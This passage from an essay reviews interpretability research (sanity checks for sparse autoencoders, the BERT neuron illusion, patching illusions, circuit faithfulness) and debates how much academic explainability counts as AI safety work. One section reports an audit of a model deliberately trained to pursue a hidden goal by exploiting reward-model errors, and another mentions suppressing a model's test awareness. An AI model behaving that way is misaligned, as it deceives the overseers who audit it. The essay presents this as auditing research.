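where p_t is the share of the activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. Heap and colleagues therefore do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Guided backpropagation had produced nearly the same map with and without training, whereas here the fault lies mainly in the score.

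### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the model. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at its random starting values. In a third version, with a "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

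| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These SAEs are only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when to use each direction. A soft-frozen direction can become 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random starting direction and u is any unit vector at right angles to it. If u is a real feature, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature, compared with about 0.02 for two typical random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Full training may therefore still add something, but the scores show that whatever it adds hardly improves results on the standard measures.

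Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, putting them into 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four SAE designs they tried reconstructed about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the features could be found, but another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

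The artificial data were probably more crowded than real activations. The SAEs for Gemma used between 80 and 320 active features in 2,304 dimensions, a smaller proportion than the artificial data's 20 in 100. Even so, a bias towards common features would be a serious weakness in a safety audit, because a model that has passed ordinary testing is likely to misbehave only rarely.

### A neuron whose meaning depended on the dataset

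In 2021, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had already found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron can seem to have a clear meaning that disappears on a different set of texts. They studied neurons in BERT's last layer by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described historical events, and in novels, to sentences about people taking things out of pockets or bags.

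To find out how common this was, they had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top-activating sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in BERT's activation space, and 14% of the random selections. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

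Bolukbasi and colleagues traced most of the effect to the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. A person who reads them will notice that topic and may mistake it for the meaning of the direction.

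The dependence on data resembles the way SHAP values change with the reference dataset, and the patterns for random directions resemble the convincing saliency maps from random networks. The paper does not cite the 2018 paper on randomization tests, but Been Kim, who co-wrote that paper, appears in its acknowledgements. Martin Wattenberg worked on both this study and TCAV, a method that already excluded concept vectors that performed no better than vectors from random pictures.

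BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, far more than chance would produce, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets. They advised testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) addresses the problem this way. It studies neurons that each promote one particular next token, using prompts from at least two parts of a varied text collection. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came from only one kind of text, and it does not examine weaker activations.

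### Interventions that create their own effect

Mechanistic researchers usually answer such doubts by intervening on the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can mislead as well. They examined subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation h that lies along a direction v, taking the new value from another run's activation h′:

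h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v.

Researchers often find the direction v by automatically searching for the one whose patch best produces the desired output. The search may combine a direction that varies with the input but has no effect on the output with another that could affect the output but does not vary in normal use.

Their toy network turns a number x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. Patching along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this result by making h₂ nonzero, though h₂ is zero on every normal input. Patching h₃ would also give 5, so someone who looked only at outputs could wrongly conclude that the network reads x from v.

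Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task, indirect object identification. They searched for a direction that encodes which name came first, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream just after it. The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed on average. A value above 100% means the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

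| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carries the signal. In the MLP, patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer, and removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. This closely resembles the failure of guided backpropagation, and they cite the 2018 tests and the BERT study as precedents. Patching along such a direction also puts the model into states it does not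 normally reach.

The finding helps explain why researchers can edit a fact in a model by changing layers that do not seem to store it. For example, a small change to one MLP's weights can make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that such edits are nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction, so an edit can work by activating a normally dormant path. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the researcher understood the mechanism.

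Atticus Geiger, who had introduced the search method, co-wrote a response. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that the definition of an illusion also rules out explanations that people would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The toy network gives the objection some support, because rotating the coordinates of its hidden layer makes v the direction that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. Both groups regarded the examples as useful, and the comparison in the table is a practical safeguard whichever definition is used.

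### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether it still reproduces the model's behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the scores of published circuits changed substantially with apparently minor choices in this procedure, such as whether to replace an activation with zero, with its average or with its value from another prompt.

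For example, suppose a circuit adds 1 to the logit of the right answer and a component outside it adds 2 on every prompt. If researchers set the outside component to zero, the circuit recovers 1 of the original 3 and scores 33%. If they set it to its average, the total is still 3 and the circuit scores 100%. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how much of the whole preference for the right answer the circuit produces, while the second measures only the part that depends on the prompt. Integrated gradients and SHAP results depend on the choice of baseline input for the same reason.

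Even with a fixed procedure, a model can have several equally good circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively and trained them on logical functions. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted the same circuit. When they started from a proposed algorithm instead, more than one algorithm could match the network's internal states under intervention.

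This lack of a unique explanation resembles Jain and Wallace's objection that very different attention weights can accompany the same prediction. Redundancy is one cause of both problems. If two attention heads do the same job, a circuit with either head is sufficient, and neither head is necessary. As Méloux and colleagues recognise, an engineer who wants to predict and change behaviour may not need a unique explanation. An auditor may need one, because a model that appears to use a harmless rule could have another path that takes over under different conditions.

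SAEs have a related weakness. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) shows that SAEs learn different features when only their random starting values differ. A single SAE therefore does not provide the definitive list of a model's concepts.

### Better baselines and a common framework

The researchers who reported these problems mostly proposed stricter comparisons instead of abandoning the methods. Heap and colleagues recommend routine tests on random models, and Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random SAEs as a check for new designs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people because the analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a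 statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against alternatives.

Barez and colleagues combine such demands in an evaluation framework with five parts:

- attribution faithfulness: whether a component's importance score matches the measured effect of intervening on it;
- completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified components account for;
- stability: whether the result survives new random seeds, settings and paraphrases of the input;
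- causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
- human interpretability: whether the explanation helps people predict the model or repair its errors.

The protocol requires comparisons with random directions, single neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes. Researchers should also compare removing a circuit with removing the same number of random components. Specificity is an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. For example, if removing a circuit lowers a model's score for deception by 6 points and its scores for two ordinary tasks by 2 points each, the specificity is 6/(6 + 2 + 2) = 0.6.

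The framework addresses most of the failures described above. The effect of the direction in GPT-2's MLP would have looked suspicious when compared with that of patching the whole activation, and neuron 221 would have failed a stability test that used several datasets. But Barez and colleagues concede that their thresholds have little theoretical basis, that the full protocol may take too much computation for large studies, and that the human tests are slow and subjective. They also complain that current research often rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones, as critics had said about saliency maps.

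The danger is greatest for a newer method that trains one language model to answer questions about another's activations. In principle, an auditor could ask what goal an activation represents. But the answering model may reconstruct the original prompt from the activation and guess from that. Its fluent answer would then be at least as easy to believe as a heatmap, but would contain no information about the computation. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such failures to be severe and widespread.

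### Practical results, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They had hoped that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would detect harmful intent in users' requests better than simple linear probes on the raw activations, especially for unfamiliar kinds of request. The SAE classifiers did worse, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. On AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, SAEs were also not competitive with simpler methods for detecting concepts or steering a model towards them.

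One reason is that an SAE computes its features from the activations and loses some information in the process, while a probe on the raw activations can use all of it. But a probe needs labelled examples, whereas an SAE lists possible features without anyone naming them first. Comparing the two on detection therefore does not test the SAE's main advantage. SAEs have also found some commercial use. The company Goodfire has described deploying SAE-based probes at Rakuten, an online retailer, to detect personal data.

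The best evidence that searching without labels has an advantage comes from an Anthropic audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting known errors in the reward models that developers use to score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

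This exercise resembles Olah's auditing game much more closely than asking people to spot a planted watermark on an X-ray does. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also questioned the model and searched its training data, which contained texts about the errors it exploited. The exercise therefore supports giving auditors more access, but it does not show how much of the success came from SAEs and how much from the data. The teams also knew there was something to find.

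Later in 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse engineering as their main goal. They proposed to start from a safety problem, choose a task on which progress is measurable, and try simple methods first. Others still pursue complete understanding, and Barez and colleagues list the ambitious and pragmatic programmes as two of six current orientations. The pragmatic programme applies the lesson of the harmful-intent experiment, in which the older and simpler tool performed better. It also gives up some of what distinguished mechanistic work from explainable AI, since a monitor can be accurate without explaining the model's computation.

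By 2026, developers were using internal methods in real safety work, though seldom as full circuit analyses. Besides the misuse probes on Claude and Gemini, one example is the suppression of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, may help auditors who do not know what to look for. It multiplies an intermediate activation h_ℓ by

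J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ,

where the average runs over many prompts and over the current and later positions in the text. The product shows which words the activation makes the model more likely to produce, including words it has not yet reached. According to Barez and colleagues, the lists were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method works token by token, so it may show "photo" when the concept is "photoperiodism".

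### Which requirements mechanistic methods meet better

Mechanistic interpretability's clearest advantage over attribution is that it can distinguish models that behave alike but compute differently. Patching in both directions separates AND from OR, which SHAP cannot do, and weights reveal whether a car detector needs windows above wheels. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition using Fourier transforms, a method its outputs alone would not have revealed. This advantage is limited because one model can have several valid circuits. If audits of two models produce different circuits, the models may differ, or the researchers may have found different circuits in models that work the same way. To compare the models, researchers need to apply the same interventions to both.

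Mechanistic methods also seem better at revealing faults that nobody was looking for, but the evidence for this is thinner. An attribution map can score only what is in the input, whereas an SAE or a Jacobian lens can point to a concept that is in neither the prompt nor the auditor's list. The hidden-objective audit succeeded in this way, but it was a single exercise that used several tools, so it doesn't show how often SAEs would find a fault on their own. SAEs also tend to miss rare features, which is another reason for caution.

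Mechanistic interpretability has not been shown to guide repairs better than earlier methods. Steering and weight editing change a model's behaviour more directly than a heatmap can. But edits can succeed even in the wrong layer, and in the harmful-intent experiment a probe beat the more detailed decomposition. LIME had helped untrained people repair a text classifier by removing misleading words, although this has no obvious equivalent for a dangerous capability spread over many layers.

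Neither approach produces explanations that reliably hold beyond the inputs tested. A model's weights are the same for every input, so a complete account of them would apply to all inputs, and researchers have nearly achieved this for very small networks. When they study language models, they still choose prompts, datasets and replacement values, and the results can depend heavily on those choices, as BERT's neuron 221 and the deception probes that failed on unfamiliar data show. Sharkey and colleagues count the ability to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs as one mark of understanding a network, and no published analysis of a large language model comes close to providing that ability.

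## How much academic explainability research should count as safety work

Circuit researchers took formulas and tests from explainability research, but this does not settle whether that research was safety work, or whether safety funders should pay for more of it. Much of the private money for AI safety comes from people connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. These donors favour neglected problems, and AI safety looks less neglected if thousands of university researchers are already solving parts of it.

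### Leech's estimate

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech argued that EA had undercounted the people working on AI safety. He declared a conflict of interest because he was a PhD student at the time. One of the earlier figures he quoted was Seb Farquhar's 2018 total of $9.09 million, which, according to a footnote, left out people who worked on transparency, auditing or verification "for other reasons". That rule would exclude almost every paper on saliency maps, LIME or SHAP.

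His argument runs as follows.

1. The group of researchers motivated by the long-term safety of AI is small, even compared with a single academic subfield.
2. Some research that makes AI more capable also makes present systems safer. Robustness is an example, because a system that breaks when its input is noisy is both less useful and less safe.
3. Some research on the safety of present systems will help people control much more advanced ones.
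4. AI safety is therefore less neglected than the usual figures imply.

He first counted researchers. On the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI act as people intend, 94 people had posted since late 2018, and he knew of 37 who worked on the subject full-time. Another list had about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI.

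To estimate how much of the academic work was relevant, he used the formula

SR = (C · CS · SL) + (S · SL).

C is the share of AI research aimed at capabilities, and S is the share aimed at short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety. Multiplying SR, the relevant share of research, by the size of the field gives the number of relevant academics. Leech then cut the result by 80%, assuming that a unit of adjacent academic work is worth a fifth of a unit of work aimed directly at AGI.

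Some invented percentages show how the formula behaves. Let the field have 90,000 people, with C = 80%, S = 5%, CS = 5% and SL = 10%. Then

SR = (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.004 + 0.005 = 0.009,

which is 810 people, or the equivalent of 162 after the discount. That is more than the 110 researchers on the 2019 list, even though less than 1% of the field counts as relevant.

SL appears in both terms, so the estimate is proportional to it. If SL is 1% instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 162 to 16. Leech acknowledged that if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, the relevance of academic work would be close to zero. He was confident that academia made a notable contribution, but not in any particular figure. He later wrote that he thought the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

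He also made several choices that lower the estimate. He left out industry, every discipline except computer science, and the best-known university centres for AI safety. He ignored the advantages of academia, such as senior researchers who can train junior ones. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave the post one of its forum prizes for July 2020, and the judge who wrote up the award praised the reasoning but was undecided about the conclusion.

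### The replies

The 70% figure that people sometimes cite against Leech's estimate comes from a comment under his post. Others in the discussion called the commenter Buck, who was very probably Buck Shlegeris. CEA's *EA Forum Prize winners for February 2020* credits Shlegeris with that month's winning post, about his reasons for working on AI safety. Buck thought there was around a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He guessed that EA safety did "something like 70%" of the work when weighted by value, which he said implied a discount much larger than 80%. He gave no calculation for this guess.

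With the invented numbers above, Buck's guess would imply a discount of 94%. If 110 safety researchers did 70% of the valuable work, everyone else did as much as another 47 safety researchers would have. Spread over 810 academics, that is about 6% of a safety researcher's contribution each. Leech's discount made the academics equivalent to 162 safety researchers, so the two estimates differ by a factor of three or four. That is less than the tenfold change from moving SL between 1% and 10%.

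Buck's reason, which matters more than his number, was that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. He also pointed out that Leech had named nine academic contributions from two decades, but thought two results from the safety community in 2019 alone were more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only those he had happened to come across. A second commenter agreed with Buck and added that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because universities have large departments that study animals.

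Ben Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, raised a different objection, that most causes get indirect help from neighbouring fields, so this help changes AI safety's ranking only if AI safety gets more of it than other causes do. Leech accepted this, but replied that the absolute amount still matters to people in the field, who need to know whether thousands of newcomers are about to join them.

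Researchers' motives may affect how useful their work is, even when they study the right topic. A commenter who signed as Vojta, probably the Vojta Kovařík whom Leech thanks in the post, asked how much less useful a person's work becomes if they have never heard of the risk it might reduce. He thought the loss might be 10%, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. If the loss is large, he argued, persuading academics to work on the problem for the right reasons would make their work much more useful.

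Two further objections apply to explainability. One commenter asked whether a piece of research advances safety more than capabilities, and thought most mainstream AI research was neutral or favoured capabilities. Explanation methods can advance capabilities, as when Zeiler and Fergus used their visualizations to build a more accurate image classifier. Another commenter distinguished research areas that can replace each other from areas that all have to succeed. Developing explanation methods and testing them seem to be areas that both have to succeed, since an untested explanation is of little use to an auditor. A large literature can therefore still neglect necessary work. In the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, new methods far outnumbered user studies.

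Later headcounts were also ambiguous about whom to include. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), 80,000 Hours estimated that between 76 and 536 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, with a mean of 196, and made a separate estimate using an adapted version of Leech's method. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put the technical figure at about 600. Because it counts people by organisation, it can miss a university researcher who spends a day a week on a relevant problem.

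For a 2024 review of AI safety research, Leech's team later searched conference papers for work that the online safety community had overlooked. He reported to the project's donors that the team had found some underappreciated academic work, but less than he had hoped. This is better evidence than a formula with guessed percentages, although the team could find only work they recognised as relevant.

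### Explainability within Leech's argument

Leech called transparency the most obvious overlap between capabilities, short-term safety and alignment, and noted that it was a core mechanism in 6 of 11 alignment proposals that Hubinger had recently summarised. By transparency he meant direct human access to the goals and properties of a trained system, which is close to Olah's auditing and very different from a heatmap for one prediction. His examples of useful academic work came mostly from reinforcement learning and theory. They included adversarial training and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers goals from behaviour.

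A later commenter, who was deploying medical-imaging models in hospitals, believed that more than 90% of explainability research had very little value for understanding how models work, and cited Adebayo and Hase as evidence. In his view, most of it aimed to increase users' trust with attractive pictures, often without measuring whether trust had increased or should have. Leech, who made the best-known argument for counting academic research, agreed that confusing trust with trustworthiness did harm and replied that he tends to ignore XAI.

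Leech's own reasoning suggests he may have been too quick. If only 10% of the works on interpretable machine learning that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted for 2024 were useful, that would be 96 papers, four times their count for mechanistic interpretability. The comparison is rough, because their search missed much of the mechanistic work and a count of papers doesn't measure their value. Still, it shows that the remaining research would not be negligible even if the commenter's 90% figure were correct.

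### The charge of isolation

Academic papers can't help safety researchers who don't read them. Stephen Casper, who led the 2023 study of planted trojans, made this complaint in a series of posts that year about academic results the safety community had rediscovered. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports the same frustration among NLP researchers, who say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability do not engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods.

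In their 2024 paper "Mechanistic?", Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe two research communities that both use the word "mechanistic" but are split socially as well as technically. Wiegreffe had contributed to the older literature, defending attention weights in the 2019 debate. According to Transformer, Saphra and Wiegreffe write that demand for supervision has drawn NLP academics into mechanistic work: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

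Academics and safety researchers both contributed to the isolation. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe", and Saphra compared their suspicion to the way people react to someone recruiting for a religion. Safety researchers built institutions that are hard for outsiders to enter. Even people who work on alignment professionally must first earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, a related forum where many academics would rather not publish.

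In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that non-academic safety researchers gave him for staying out of machine-learning venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others did not know how to write papers for those venues, or were too busy. None of these reasons implies that they had nothing to learn from the academic literature.

It is hard to say how much harm the isolation did. Seven years passed between the randomization tests for saliency maps and their first broad use on sparse autoencoders. Earlier use might have led to more cautious claims about automatic interpretability scores. By contrast, Hanna and colleagues knew the saliency literature and fixed edge attribution patching within about a year.

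### Reasons for working separately

The main defence of a separate community is that it can work faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in this field. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI within two years might think it wrong to spend any time writing papers.

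Academic peer review has also become a weaker safeguard. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many now hand the work to ChatGPT that the conference ICML has condemned the practice in its ethics rules. Machine-learning researchers in all areas post papers before review, and their colleagues have usually read the important ones by the time of the conference. Transformer acknowledges that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host quick, detailed discussions that traditional venues rarely offer.

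Academics also have less access to leading models. Training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI said academic computer science is not set up for that. This is a good argument for studying the newest models inside companies, but a weaker one for doing interpretability research in general there, because much of the research on circuits uses GPT-2 small, which runs on an ordinary computer.

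These defences justify publishing quickly and outside journals, but not ignoring what others have published. An afternoon spent reading an old paper may even save months of rediscovering its results. *The role of academia in AI safety* adds that publishing forces researchers to make vague problems concrete and gives them close feedback, while universities offer mentoring that an independent researcher lacks. Buck doubted the value of that mentoring, as his impression was that most academics who supervise safety research had few good ideas about long-term alignment.

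Companies also screen their own research. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff ran a large internal review process, and that their comments were mostly about appearances. He said the prospect of review affected which projects people were willing to start. A university researcher who finds that a popular method fails needs approval from fewer people to publish the result.

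### A decade with almost no returns?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, takes the long-term problem seriously. With Laura Hiscott, he argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that more than a decade of interpretability research had produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. They wanted funders to scale the research down and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

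Part of their case is theoretical. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph. They reasoned that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could replace the model with something far simpler. A shorter account will keep the general pattern but lose the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong objection to explaining a whole model, and it agrees with the finding that sparse autoencoders tend to miss rare features. It is weaker against explaining one behaviour, because an auditor checking whether a model detects that it is being tested does not need to explain everything else the model can do.

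They also cite a series of disappointments: feature visualization, saliency maps, the BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset, sparse autoencoders, and a 2023 DeepMind study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Researchers in that study took months to find a group of components involved in one task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

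Hendrycks and Hiscott's entry on saliency maps overstates its evidence. They write that, according to a 2020 paper, the output of "this method" barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. That description fits 2018 tests by Adebayo and colleagues, in which guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed but the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did respond to the random weights. The caption under the essay's illustration names only guided backpropagation. The finding therefore counts against one family of saliency maps, but the essay applies it to all of them. Better evidence for the general claim was available, including experiments in which several kinds of map failed to expose a cue that nobody had mentioned.

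The list also presents another field's failures as failures of mechanistic interpretability. A saliency map over pixels meets neither of the criteria that Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic work, since it examines no internal component and tests no causal claim. The essay's figure of "more than a decade" depends on including such methods. They can be counted as part of a shared history, but then the account should also include the useful results of academic research on model internals.

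Some of those results support the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. They favour representation engineering and mention several of their own team's uses of it, such as making models more honest. Its basic operations are close to linear probes and concept vectors, which came from earlier research on representations. The misuse monitors on Claude and Gemini, which appeared after the essay, fit Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for simple methods that work at a higher level than circuits. The monitors also make it hard to argue that research on model internals has had no practical benefit.

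### Who counts as academic

Leech's estimate and the charge of isolation both depend on separating academic research from other research, which is difficult for explainability. LIME and SHAP came from the University of Washington, but integrated gradients and TCAV came from Google, as did most of the team behind the 2018 randomization tests. All of this work appeared at academic conferences, and academics built on it.

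Leech sorted people partly by motive and partly by employer. He estimated that perhaps a third of EA safety work took place at universities, and counted that work only as EA to avoid counting it twice. He left companies out of the academic total, noting that they published about a tenth as many AI papers as universities did. The table applies his rules to four works, including two that appeared after his post.

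| Work | Where the researchers worked | Class under Leech's rules |
|---|---|---|
| *Network Dissection* (2017) | MIT | Academic |
| *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) | Mostly Google | Neither, because it is company research from outside a safety team |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) | Mostly Anthropic | EA safety |
| *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) | Universities in Amsterdam and Haifa, with OpenAI and Open Philanthropy support | Probably EA safety |

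The 2018 paper is left out of the count, although mechanistic researchers have since reused its tests. The 2024 paper comes from university researchers but would probably count as the safety community's work because of who funded it. Someone who wants to credit academia could instead sort the same four papers by publication culture and get a different total.

### What the money pays for

Totals of safety spending depend on the same choice. DARPA's explainable-AI programme helped fund Network Dissection, but the programme's aims were military. Farquhar's rule would therefore exclude that money, even if safety researchers found the paper useful.

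Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". The recipients include universities, non-profits and individuals, and the sum covers far more than interpretability, so it can't be compared with spending on explainability. Transformer adds that US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, which is why the field depends on a few private donors.

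Some public funding is broader. The UK's AI Security Institute says on its *Grants* page that its grants support research on the most pressing problems in AI security and safety. That wording could cover a university team with no particular interest in AGI. Private donors have sometimes funded such teams too. A reply to Leech mentioned the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for AI safety proposals, which funded some academics from outside EA.

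The hospital commenter thought that the donors' priorities had drifted. He argued that companies already have strong reasons to make models robust and explainable, because customers demand it and European law entitles some people to an explanation, so a donor who pays for the same research adds little. He made an exception for tools that produce and check mechanistic explanations, which he considered very neglected. His advice to a funder would therefore be nearly the opposite of Hendrycks and Hiscott's, although he shared their low opinion of saliency maps.

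### Four kinds of credit

People who argue about academia's "contribution" to AI safety often mean different things by the word. Explainability research could have contributed tools that the field uses unchanged, methods that it adapted, standards of evidence, or trained researchers.

The case for counting academic explainability research as safety work is narrowest when it rests on tools. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps remain common in ordinary debugging, but the academic tool that AI companies use on live traffic is the probe, which draws little from work on post-hoc explanation.

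The contribution of adapted methods is clearer, because circuit researchers now apply several saliency formulas to internal activations. A method can contribute in this way even if the heatmaps it was designed to produce were unreliable.

Mechanistic interpretability took its standards of evidence from academic explainability research with fewer changes than anything else it borrowed. Later tests of sparse autoencoders and of interventions cite the 2018 paper "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" as precedent. Credit for these standards belongs to a small number of papers that criticized existing explanation methods, many of whose authors worked at Google, and not to the much larger number that proposed new ones.

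Trained people are the hardest to count, because a career has many causes. Yonatan Belinkov went from probing and causal mediation to circuit discovery, and Wiegreffe from the attention debate to the argument over the word "mechanistic". Leech is also an example. His personal site, *argmin gravitas*, lists a doctorate from the University of Bristol and a 2023 paper on steering language models by adding to their activations. But the doctorate was not in explainability, and general training in machine learning might have prepared him just as well. There is also no shortage of recruits now. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

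### What would have happened anyway

The credit a result deserves is separate from the difference it made, which depends on how soon others would have found it. Suppose circuit researchers would have discovered after six months that averaging gradients along a path solves the problem of a flat gradient at the input. Then the earlier paper on integrated gradients saved them six months, however much they now rely on the method.

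When safety researchers reinvent an academic method, the academics deserve credit for finding it first, but the reinvention also shows that people could find it without having read their work. The clearest example is the first-order estimate in attribution patching, which is ordinary calculus. The randomization tests are a less clear case. Other sciences had similar controls, and probing researchers devised their own, so someone would probably have tried a random network eventually. But researchers had published saliency maps for five years before a systematic test appeared, and persuasive pictures might have gone unchecked for longer in a smaller field.

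A donor who discounts academic work because it would have happened anyway should ask whether the same is true of the mechanistic research that donors have funded. In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a forum post in favour of the safety community, one commenter doubted that the community had made interpretability start earlier or grow faster, since companies have a commercial reason to understand their products. Vision researchers had also begun looking inside networks before most safety money arrived. However, Olah's emphasis on auditing for unknown faults seems to have come from a concern with safety, and commercial demand alone might have produced more tools for explaining single decisions.
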